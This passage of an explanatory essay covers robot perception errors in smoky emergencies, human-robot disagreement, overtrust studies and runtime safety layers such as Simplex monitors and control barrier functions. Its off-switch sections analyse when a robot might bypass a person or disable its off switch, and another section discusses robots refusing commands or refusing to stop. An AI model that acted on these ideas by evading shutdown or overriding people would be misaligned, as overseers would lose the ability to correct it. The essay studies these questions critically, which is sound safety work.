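In a smoke-filled corridor, only scattered traces of a body may be visible. A long-established test of human perception is similar. It shows a moving person as a few dots at the joints, and people easily recognise the figure and what it is doing. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model described a slightly rotated still image of such a figure as a constellation. The paper adds that later models did markedly better, although small rotations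 could still disrupt recognition.

In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 158 clips of one figure and 70 clips of two figures interacting. For each clip, the model chose the action from three labels, so random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

| | One figure (%) | Two figures (%) |
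|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1 | 41.3 |
| Two human participants | 93.3 | 93.5 |

Guessing on 158 questions gives a score between about 26% and 41% in 19 cases out of 20, so hardly any of these results is clearly better than guessing. The comparison is limited because only two people took part, the models received just eight small consecutive frames from each clip, and all six models are from 2025 or earlier.

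Newer tests still find large gaps between people and models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures. Three people independently answered each question correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, and 27.5% of those about counting. The researchers removed questions that were easy for models, so these figures do not show how often a model would fail on everyday pictures.

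Vision models do better than people on some tasks and much worse on others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared them on 13 tasks. On one task, people scored 93.3% and the best model 7.2%, but on another a model beat people by 26.7 percentage points. People also make visual errors that machines may not share. Some still images appear to rotate when people look at them, and most of the motion-detecting models in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) did not reproduce the effect. Because people and models make different errors, a firefighter cannot assume that a robot that does well on tasks people find hard will also do well on tasks they find easy.

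A robot that meets people makes its most worrying errors when it mistakes an emergency for ordinary activity. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 865 thermal clips of people performing 62 actions. The models often labelled staggering as walking, and pushing or punching someone as conversation. In a separate comparison on longer recordings, ordinary video raised the number of correctly identified events by 59% on average. That suggests using both kinds of camera, but only the thermal one may work in smoke.

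### Expectation, stress and attention

The firefighter took the man for a carpet partly because corridors often contain carpets. Expectations usually help people see quickly in poor conditions, but can mislead them. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, give the example of a first responder who mistakes a red costume for blood and so overlooks a real hazard nearby. People may also stop looking too soon. In *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior* (2026), most participants in some scenes chose the nearer of the possible targets without taking another step, although a farther one was still plausible. In other scenes, they moved to get a better view of a partly hidden target.

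Stress tends to narrow attention. Witnesses to an armed robbery often remember the weapon better than the robber's face, an effect psychologists call weapon focus. If the robot radios the firefighter about a possible pistol, she may concentrate on the man's hand and fail to notice that he isn't breathing. People can also miss obvious things when their attention is divided. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The firefighter's attention is divided among the ceiling, the radio and her air supply.

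A machine's learned expectations can override what is in the picture. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested two models on 355 pairs of images in which a construction worker was either near an excavator or safely away from it. Qwen2.5-VL correctly labelled 300 of the 355 near images hazardous, but only 92 of the 355 far ones safe. InternVL3.5 labelled all 710 images hazardous, regardless of the worker's distance from the excavator.

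Models also tend to mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. Indukuri and colleagues tested six models on generated images, half of which showed a hazard. When the prompt took them through the question step by step, the models caught 96 to 99% of the hazards, but 27 to 40% of the images they called hazardous were not. When the models were shown four worked examples beforehand, the share of false alarms fell to 18 to 25%, but they caught only 79 to 90% of the hazards. The share of false alarms would be higher where hazards are rarer than in this test. A man lying in a corridor with an object in his hand is unusual, which could make a model more likely to mistake the object for a pistol.

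### History, purpose and identity

Some facts needed to interpret the scene are not visible. A neighbour may have told the firefighter that the man has severe asthma, which explains both the collapse and the object. The robot has the same image but not this information. The robot may also have information the firefighter lacks, such as a list of residents and their medical conditions.

A model may correctly identify what it sees but miss the meaning. For example, a robot could label a raised hand correctly and still not treat it as a request to stop. In *SafeGesture* (2026), GPT-4o recognised hand gestures 98.4% of the time but judged what they meant for safety correctly only 53.3% of the time. A fixed rule that ignored the picture would have done better. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result shows why a vendor's figure for recognition is weak evidence of understanding.

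### How people misjudge what a robot knows

The firefighter also has a mental picture of the robot, which may be wrong. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, using a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The paper distinguishes knowledge about objects from knowledge about actions, and general knowledge from knowledge about the current scene, so the person's model and the robot's can differ in four ways.

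| What the person wrongly assumes | Example with the robot arm | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | It has no entry for pineapples | It has no entry for inhalers |
| The robot has detected this object in the current scene | It has not registered the purple mug that the user wants | It knows what inhalers are but has not detected the one in the man's hand |
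| The robot can perform this kind of action | It never learned to cut apples | It never learned to drag a person |
| The robot can perform this action now | It can pour, but has not registered that it is holding the flask | It can open doors, but its records wrongly show this one as already open |

They add a "false divergence", in which the person suspects a disagreement that does not exist, as when someone asks why the robot cannot pick up an apple that it can pick up. Distinguishing these problems helps because each needs a different response. During a fire, the firefighter can correct the robot's wrong record of the door, but she cannot teach it to drag people.

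In all four cases, the person expects too much of the robot, but expecting too little can also be dangerous. If the firefighter assumes that the robot cannot drag the man, she may kneel beside him just as it starts to pull. The method of Besch and colleagues begins when a user asks why something isn't possible, so it offers little help when nobody has noticed a disagreement. If the user disputes the answer, the robot can overwrite its own record with the user's reading, though whether it should always do so is a separate question.

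### Silent failure

When a robot's lidar stops working and reports an error, people know about the failure. In a silent failure, the robot acts confidently on a wrong state estimate and reports no fault. For example, hot air may warm a corridor floor to about body temperature, so that a man on it no longer stands out in the thermal image, while smoke makes the lidar unreliable. The robot's map then shows clear floor, and the robot drives into him.

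Or, who runs a company in this field, gives a formal definition. Let M be 1 if the action is acceptable given the true state of the world, and 0 if it is not. Let V be 1 if the robot's evidence at that moment is good enough to justify acting, and 0 if it is not. A silent failure occurs when:

**the system authorises the action, and M = 0 or V = 0**

This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes lucky outcomes. If the robot drives on with the same poor readings and the corridor happens to be empty, M is 1 but V is 0, so it still counts. A fire service that records only collisions would miss all of these cases. The robot has only its own estimate of the world and cannot observe M directly at the time, so a monitor that looks for bad state estimates during operation has to use V.

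Current models are unreliable at declining questions they can't answer, which limits the obvious remedy of giving them that option. Hu and Chen gave models the option to decline and removed the correct answer from half of the questions. Qwen3.6-27B declined only 6.1% of the questions that had no correct answer. RoboBrain2.5, a model built for robots, declined 98.5% of them, but it also declined nearly all the questions that had a correct answer.

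A model may also register a change without acting on it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three vision-language-action models on videos in which a hazard developed into visible harm. The models' internal activity changed as the harm approached, but their first movement was mostly towards the danger. Much of that internal change reflected movement in the picture rather than the danger itself, so it is uncertain how much of the danger the models had detected.

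### When sensors agree

How much a second sensor's confirmation adds to the reliability of a reading depends on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor misses 1% of the people present and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or one person in 10,000.

If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause that makes both fail together, that cause produces a joint miss in 0.1% of cases. Each sensor also misses independently in the other 0.9% of cases where it fails, and these misses coincide in about 0.008% of cases. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 people in 10,000, roughly eleven times the result of the simple calculation. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all three miss in 0.1% of cases.

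A robot's sensors often share causes of failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that duplicate components may depend on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply. Smoke in a corridor can blind the camera and the lidar at the same time. Two different sensors may also feed one model, so a mistaken assumption in that model can affect how it interprets both. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer how often the sensors failed together in tests under the conditions of use, because this can't be worked out from each sensor's separate error rate.

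A person's agreement with the robot also calls for caution. If the firefighter has already heard about a possible pistol and then sees one in the smoke, her confirmation is not independent. An operator outside the building who watches the robot's video sees the scene from the same viewpoint, through the same smoke and with the same delay. A second firefighter who arrives from the other end and has not heard the robot's report would provide much stronger evidence.

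## Deciding whose reading prevails in a disagreement

Suppose the search robot reports a person on the floor of the smoky corridor, while the firefighter sees only a carpet. If there is time, combining the two readings is usually better than choosing one.

### Combining the readings

Say that one such corridor in eleven contains a person, so the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 10. In tests, the robot reported a person in 80% of occupied corridors and 4% of empty ones. Its report is therefore 20 times as likely if somebody is there, and it multiplies the odds by 20. The firefighter sees nobody in 95% of empty corridors, but also in 19% of occupied ones. Her reading is five times as likely if the corridor is empty, so it divides the odds by 5:

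**(1/10) × 20 ÷ 5 = 0.4**

Odds of 0.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 29% that a person is there. The robot's report alone would give 67%, and the firefighter's alone 2%. Whether to search depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a person behind is ten times as bad as searching an empty corridor, searching is justified above a probability of about 9%, so the firefighter should search even though she is probably right about the carpet.

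The multiplication is valid only if the observers' errors are independent. Multiplying in a matching report from a second robot would raise the probability to 89%, but if both robots run the same model in the same smoke, the true probability may stay near 29%.

The factors may also be wrong. The robot's factor of 20 comes from tests, and in thicker smoke the correct factor might be only 2. The probability would then drop to about 4%, below the threshold for a search. A firefighter under a burning ceiling has no time for this calculation, and she would not know what factor to give her own glance.

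*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that people average the two probabilities. Averaging 67% and 2% gives 34%, which is close to the correct 29%. Averaging does worse when the observers agree. If the firefighter had also seen a person, the average would be about 64%, but two independent sightings should raise the probability to 97%.

### The off-switch game

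Sometimes the disagreement is about what the person wants, and the robot's designer has to decide whether the person can stop the robot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this as a game in which the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to produce as much value as possible for the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth.

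Suppose a care robot is about to help a resident out of bed. Helping is worth +10 if she wants to get up and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that she does. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows the help only when she wants it, so the expected value is 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

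In general, with U as the value of the action to the person, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

**E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)  and  E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)**

In this example, the robot's two gains from waiting for her decision are 6 and 4. Neither gain can be negative, so the robot never does worse by leaving its off switch working. Even if it is 99% sure that she wants to get up, it gains 0.1 by waiting. Her decision gives the robot information, because she switches it off only when the action would be bad for her.

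The result assumes that the resident knows what is good for her, always chooses accordingly, and that waiting for her answer does no harm. If she chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only while e is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

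A robot that fails silently can be confident but wrong, which gives it the least reason to wait when someone most needs to stop it. Making every robot less certain also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also warn that if a robot can learn what the person wants in some other way, it may do better to disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide.

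### When each side sees something the other does not

The original game gives the person all the relevant information, but the firefighter can't see the thermal image. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes cases where the person and the machine each have information the other lacks. It keeps the assumptions that both have the same goal, the person is rational and asking has no downside.

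In one of their examples, an assistant helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
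| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Overall, always asking is worth 1 on average.

The assistant does best by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Its request then lets her infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although it has no goal of its own, because asking selectively is its only way to tell her what it has seen. A robot that requests approval for every door has the same communication problem, because its requests don't show whether a door is hot or cold.

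An assistant can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, changing what either one knows can have unexpected effects. In one example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant asks less often once the person can see the full version number of her system. In another, it asks less often after losing some of its own information.

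Limited communication can also reduce deference. In another example, the assistant may see one of two rare, dangerous situations or a common, mostly harmless one. If it can't send messages, its best plan is always to defer to the person. If it can choose between two messages, it defers only in the dangerous situations and uses the messages to tell the person which one it has seen. It acts at once in the common situation, because deferring there would mean reusing one of the messages and making it ambiguous. If each dangerous situation comes up 1% of the time, the assistant now defers in only 2% of cases. With a third message, it can go back to always deferring. Under the paper's exact payoffs, a two-message plan that always defers does equally well, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie, so the conclusion holds.

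A robot with a small set of standard alerts is in a similar position. Communication still never lowers the best achievable payoff, so the robot should be able to send what it has actually seen, such as the thermal image. The picture it sends must be honest, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an ideal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes.

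### Making the robot defer anyway

A designer can use software or a physical lock to make the robot wait for a person every time, even when another plan has a higher payoff. In the file example, this lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1, a loss of 43%.

That loss assumes that the assistant always identifies the code correctly. If it mistakes one type for the other in a share e of cases, its plan is worth 7/4 − 2e, while always asking is worth 1. Compulsory asking is therefore better if the assistant is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. If the penalty for a crash were 50 instead of 5, that threshold would fall to about 6%. The case for making a robot defer is strongest when a mistake would be severe and nobody has measured how often the robot misreads the scene.

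Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about. For instance, she may value being asked. But the model also leaves out the harm caused by waiting, which may be the greatest harm in an emergency.

### When people follow the robot anyway

Giving a person the final decision achieves little if that person just follows the robot. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a mock fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from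 the marked doorway they had used to enter.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. The team also tested variations, such as having an experimenter say that the robot had broken down. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit, according to Robinette's count reported in R&D World. Some people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

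This is striking but limited evidence of overtrust. Most of the volunteers were students, and they knew they were in a study. A result of 13 out of 13 is also compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%. Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to lead people to an exit. The dark room is better evidence because people could see that something was wrong.

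Online simulations give a different picture. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had 480 people play through an office emergency with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led them to an exit or pointed them towards the next robot. Some participants had earlier seen it take a roundabout route, and some saw a crowd running the other way. These are the shares that followed the robot:

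| | Robot leads the way | Robot points to the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd | 12% | 3% |

*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that in a virtual maze, a single robot failure reduced participants' following of the robot by 50% in an emergency and by 30% when only a cash bonus was at stake. The emergency made these participants more cautious, the opposite of what the mock fire suggested.

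Physical danger may explain the difference. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel their own health depends on it, partly because this shifts responsibility away from them. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later ran a physical experiment, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, in which they set off a smoke alarm without warning and 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people readily follow such robots, but the overall figure doesn't show how they respond to one they have seen fail. Wagner (2021) says in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that his laboratory has had mixed success confirming simulation results physically. For a fire service, the physical experiments are probably the better guide.

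The problem also occurs outside evacuations. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none said they had followed it blindly. However, that finding rests on what participants wrote about themselves, and self-reports can differ from behavior. In the maze with the cash bonus, people said they had lost trust in the robot and then mostly kept following it.

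Explanations may not help either. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. This is useful when the robot is right, but a persuasive explanation can also lead people the wrong way. In his design principles, Wagner wants evacuation robots to act as authority figures so that people leave promptly, but he also says that no robot is better than one that increases the risk.

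### Four rules for allocating authority

There is rarely time to combine readings properly, so most organisations will need a rule for whose reading prevails. The table compares the rules using the accuracy figures for the corridor. The comparison assumes that all sources make mistakes independently and that the third source is as accurate as the robot. One of the rules lets either side start a search.

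| Rule | Occupied corridors searched | Empty corridors searched |
|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | 81% | 5% |
| The robot always wins | 80% | 4% |
| Both must agree to start | 65% | 0.2% |
| Either may start | 96% | 9% |
| A third source settles disagreements | 90% | 0.5% |

If leaving a person behind is ten times as bad as a needless search, letting either side start the search causes about half as much loss as leaving the decision to one of them, and requiring both to agree is the worst rule. If the ceiling is about to collapse and a needless search is nine times as bad as a missed person, requiring agreement is the best rule. Consulting a third source does well in both cases only if the time it takes is ignored. An organisation should therefore choose the rule separately for each action, just as it should decide separately whether each action needs review.

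Always letting the human's reading prevail makes it clear who is responsible, and it works well when the person can see the scene. It fails when the person is mistaken or distracted, or has no right to give orders. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017), the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a distracted owner who tells a household robot to pour olive oil on the salad, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, where it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. In another example, a prankster sends a care robot to buy pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench.

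Always letting the robot's reading prevail can work for a narrow task in which the robot has proved more accurate than the people present. For example, a bystander can't overrule a defibrillator to shock a normal heartbeat. The difficulty is deciding whether a case belongs to the task. A robot authorised to drag unconscious people out of smoke may encounter a man with a broken neck, and if it doesn't detect the injury, it will treat him as an ordinary case. Someone else therefore needs the power to declare that the narrow task has ended.

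A third source helps settle a disagreement only if it provides new evidence, which a remote operator watching the robot's own video usually can't do. The rule for deciding whose reading prevails also has to cover what happens if the third source doesn't respond in time.

One rule for dangerous machines is that both the robot and the human must agree before it starts, but either can stop it. This works when stopping is safe, such as when a robot is about to give an injection. It is riskier when stopping could cause harm, such as when a robot is pressing on a bleeding wound. If the robot and the nurse each have a 1% chance per minute of wrongly deciding to stop, the chance of a wrong stop within 20 minutes is 18% if only one of them can stop the robot and 33% if either can. Each extra person with a stop button increases the risk. The same problem arises when a robot is carrying someone down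 a staircase or holding up a fallen beam.

The original off-switch game misses this problem because it gives stopping a fixed value of zero. Garber and colleagues let the value of stopping depend on the situation, so it can be negative. In practice, designers would treat stopping as another action the robot can take, with its own losses. For the wound, the rule might be that either side can call for a stop, but the robot keeps up the pressure until a person's hand has replaced it. Choosing a safe state for the robot to enter is a separate design problem.

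### Robots that refuse a command

Briggs and Scheutz argue that robots should be able to refuse mistaken commands. Before obeying, their small humanoid robots check whether they know how to do the task, whether they are physically able to do it, whether they can do it now, whether their role obliges them to obey this person, and whether the action would break a rule or cause needless damage. In one test, a robot near the edge of a table refused to walk forward because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge and the person caught it.

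The test shows that a refusal can prompt a person to supply missing information. But the safeguard was easy to defeat because the robot couldn't check whether the promise was true. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it.

Refusals also influence people. In another experiment, participants told a robot to knock down a tower of cans that it said it had built. When the robot obeyed without protest, everyone had it knock the tower down. When it objected and eventually made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. Scientific American presents this as a sign that a robot's refusal can change people's minds about what to do. But the robot had no good reason to refuse, so the experiment equally suggests that people may give way to a robot that is wrong.

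A robot's refusal to stop is much harder to justify than its refusal to start. Refusing to start is acceptable for many actions, provided that a person can do the task some other way. If a robot won't pour oil on a salad, for example, a person can pour it instead. But a robot that won't stop pulling on someone's arm can cause an injury that nobody nearby is strong enough to prevent. Refusing to stop makes sense only for specific actions that are known to be dangerous to interrupt, such as pressing on a wound, and even then the robot should let a person take over as soon as they are ready.

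### Disagreements that better accuracy cannot settle

Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, draw on a roundtable at Oxford in May 2025 about doctors who disagree with AI systems. They describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission.

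Pozzi and Jongsma write that many researchers try to settle disagreements between a doctor and a system by working out which is in a better position to know. They consider this too simple, because the decision also depends on values, on how people weigh risks and benefits, and on practical limits such as the number of free beds. They ask whether doctors should tell patients about the disagreement and how patients' preferences should count. Some disagreements may be useful because they make people reconsider.

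They don't offer a procedure, and a robot with seconds to act has no time for a discussion. Still, the corridor calculation supports their main point. The doctor and the system could both estimate a 10% chance of a heart problem and still reach different decisions about admission, because they weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary night in hospital differently. The patient can say which risk seems worse, but an unconscious man in a corridor can't. The fire service therefore has to decide how to weigh the losses before it sends in a robot, and it can ask the building's residents while they can still answer.

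## Building safeguards that hold when the robot's perception is wrong

A rule for whose reading prevails works only if somebody notices a disagreement. Some failures go unnoticed, so the robot also needs safeguards that limit the harm from a wrong state estimate. The simplest safeguards depend least on perception, but they also account least for what the robot is doing.

### Limits on force, speed and reach

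A robot arm with weak motors can't push hard, whatever its cameras detect. A mechanical stop can keep the arm away from a patient's face. A speed limit makes collisions milder, because halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Soft materials also reduce the harm when control fails, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. Such limits hold even when the robot misreads the scene, if they are built into the hardware or rely only on the robot's measurements of its own joints and motors.

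Limits on a robot's force and speed don't prevent every injury. A needle can pierce an eye with very little force, and boiling water scalds at any speed. Strict limits also make a robot less useful, since an arm too weak to hurt anyone couldn't drag an unconscious man out of a corridor. The manufacturer should therefore set the limits separately for each of the robot's actions.

Some monitors tighten the limits when a person comes close. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes one for robots that work beside people. The monitor compares the person's distance, the robot's speed and the contact force with fixed thresholds, then chooses the mildest response that its policy allows.

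| Risk level | Typical trigger | Mildest response allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The person is beyond the warning distance | Continue |
| Warning | The person is within the warning distance | Slow down |
| Danger | The person is within the stop distance | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Someone has triggered an emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Too much force or speed can raise the risk level but never lower it. Rashid used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the monitor never lets the robot continue when the policy forbids it. The proofs do not cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds. If a person is 30 centimetres away but the camera reports two metres, the monitor lets the robot continue, and the proofs still hold. The force threshold may still catch the mistake, but only after the robot has touched the person.

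### Stopping distance

A moving robot should be able to stop within the space that it knows to be clear. Or gives the formula behind the warehouse example, where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, and a the braking deceleration:

**stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + safety margin**

At 1.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot travels 0.30 metres during the 0.25-second delay and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 m/s². Adding the 0.2-metre margin gives a total of 0.95 metres.

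If lidar reports one metre of clear floor but may be wrong by 20 centimetres, the robot can count on only 0.8 metres. Solving the formula for v gives a maximum speed of 1.04 metres per second for that distance. The robot can slow to that speed or less, stop and look from another angle, or take another route.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second when an obstacle appears 0.8 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, it needs 0.75 metres and stops five centimetres short. On a wet floor that reduces its deceleration to 1.2 m/s², it would need 0.90 metres and hit the obstacle.

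The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, they cover 1.4 metres in the one second the robot takes to stop, so the clearance needed rises from 0.95 to 2.35 metres.

### A simple backup controller

A stopping rule helps only if something enforces it when the main software fails. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, enforces such rules with three parts. A complex controller normally runs the robot and may be a learned model that nobody can fully verify. A much simpler safety controller can bring the robot to safety. A monitor detects when the robot is close to violating a safety rule and switches control from the complex controller to the simpler one.

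The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines this as a state from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A robot rolling towards a wall is in a recoverable state while it has enough room to stop, but after that even a perfect safety controller can't prevent the collision.

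Engineers differ on how much they need to prove about the backup controller in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, some put most of the verification effort into the backup controller and the monitor. Others don't verify the backup controller in advance but check its plan during operation, so that the robot can always return to the latest plan that passed.

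The design protects against unforeseen faults in the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of work before deployment can anticipate everything a learned system will encounter, so this protection is the design's main attraction for such systems. But if the monitor and the safety controller use the same wrong map as the learned model, all three will treat the man on the floor as empty space.

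*Perception Simplex* (2022) addresses part of this problem in self-driving cars. A second detector, which uses no machine learning, searches the lidar data for obstacles that the learned model has missed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain when it is certain to find one. With y as the obstacle's height and x as its distance, the condition is:

**y ≥ kx + b**

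The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. If k is 0.05 and b is five centimetres, the detector is certain to find a person lying on the floor, 25 centimetres high, from four metres away, but an outstretched hand, eight centimetres high, only from 0.6 metres. To stop short of the hand, the robot in the earlier example could travel no faster than 0.8 metres per second. Engineers can therefore derive a safe speed without relying on the learned model.

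The guarantee covers whether an obstacle is present, but not whether it is identified correctly. It also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, so it may not hold in smoke or around moving people. When the safety layer intervenes, the car stops completely and abandons its mission, which may be the wrong response for a robot carrying someone out of a fire. Bansal and colleagues propose that the safety layer first send the violated limit back to the planner, which would then choose a new action. The safety layer would brake only if that action also failed the check.

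They also prove that the safety layer may take from the learned model only what the model's obstacle detector doesn't depend on. It may use the model's lane markings, for example, but not an image-processing step that the obstacle detector also uses, because a single fault there could disable both the learned detector and the safety layer's own. A buyer can ask which cameras, maps and programs the safety layer shares with the model it checks, since a safety layer that fails along with the model adds little, just as sensors that fail together do.

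### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function instead adjusts the robot's commands continuously. The designer defines a function h of the state x that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. Near a patient, h could be the distance to the patient minus half a metre. Every command u must then satisfy:

**ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0**

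Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The safety margin may therefore shrink no faster than a limit that falls as the margin does, and once the margin is used up it may not shrink at all. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, a robot with a margin of one metre may approach at up to one metre per second, but at 20 centimetres the limit drops to 20 centimetres per second.

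The software usually makes the smallest change to the main controller's command that satisfies the inequality, so a robot far from the patient moves as the main controller commanded. A robot that starts in the safe region stays there as long as the inequality holds.

However, the inequality requires the exact true state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) stress in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. Suppose the robot estimates that the patient is 1.5 metres away, but the real distance is 0.7 metres. The inequality permits one metre per second at the estimated distance but only 0.2 at the real one. The robot therefore approaches five times too fast, even though its software does every calculation correctly.

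### Checking against the worst possible state

The robot can instead check each action against every state that might be true. Let U be that set of states, and write each safety constraint as a quantity cₖ(a, s) that is zero or less when action a is acceptable in state s. Or's conservative rule lets the robot act only if:

**the largest value of cₖ(a, s), over all constraints k and all states s in U, is at most 0**

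If the measured distance of 1.5 metres could be off by 0.8 metres, the robot must treat the patient as 0.7 metres away and approach at 0.2 metres per second. If a better sensor reduces the possible error to 0.3 metres, the robot may approach at 0.7 metres per second. When smoke or a delay makes the state less certain, the set of possible states grows, more actions fail the check, and the robot slows down or stops.

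Researchers have built this idea into barrier functions. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a version that allows for errors in a learned perception system. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

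That version needs a known limit on the error, and Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to construct even where an ordinary barrier function exists. Their alternative doesn't require knowing the limit in advance. The robot stays within the original safe region when errors are small and within a somewhat bigger one when they are larger, so it might keep 40 centimetres from the patient instead of 50. They can guarantee that such a function exists only if the commands are unlimited, which real motors don't allow.

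These methods cope better with measurement errors than with recognition errors. If the robot has mistaken the man in the corridor for clear floor, allowing for a 30-centimetre error in his position doesn't help, because the state estimate doesn't include him. The set of possible states has to include someone lying in any space that the sensors have not positively shown to be clear. The stopping rule should therefore use the distance known to be clear, not the distance to the nearest detected obstacle.

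### Asking for help when uncertain

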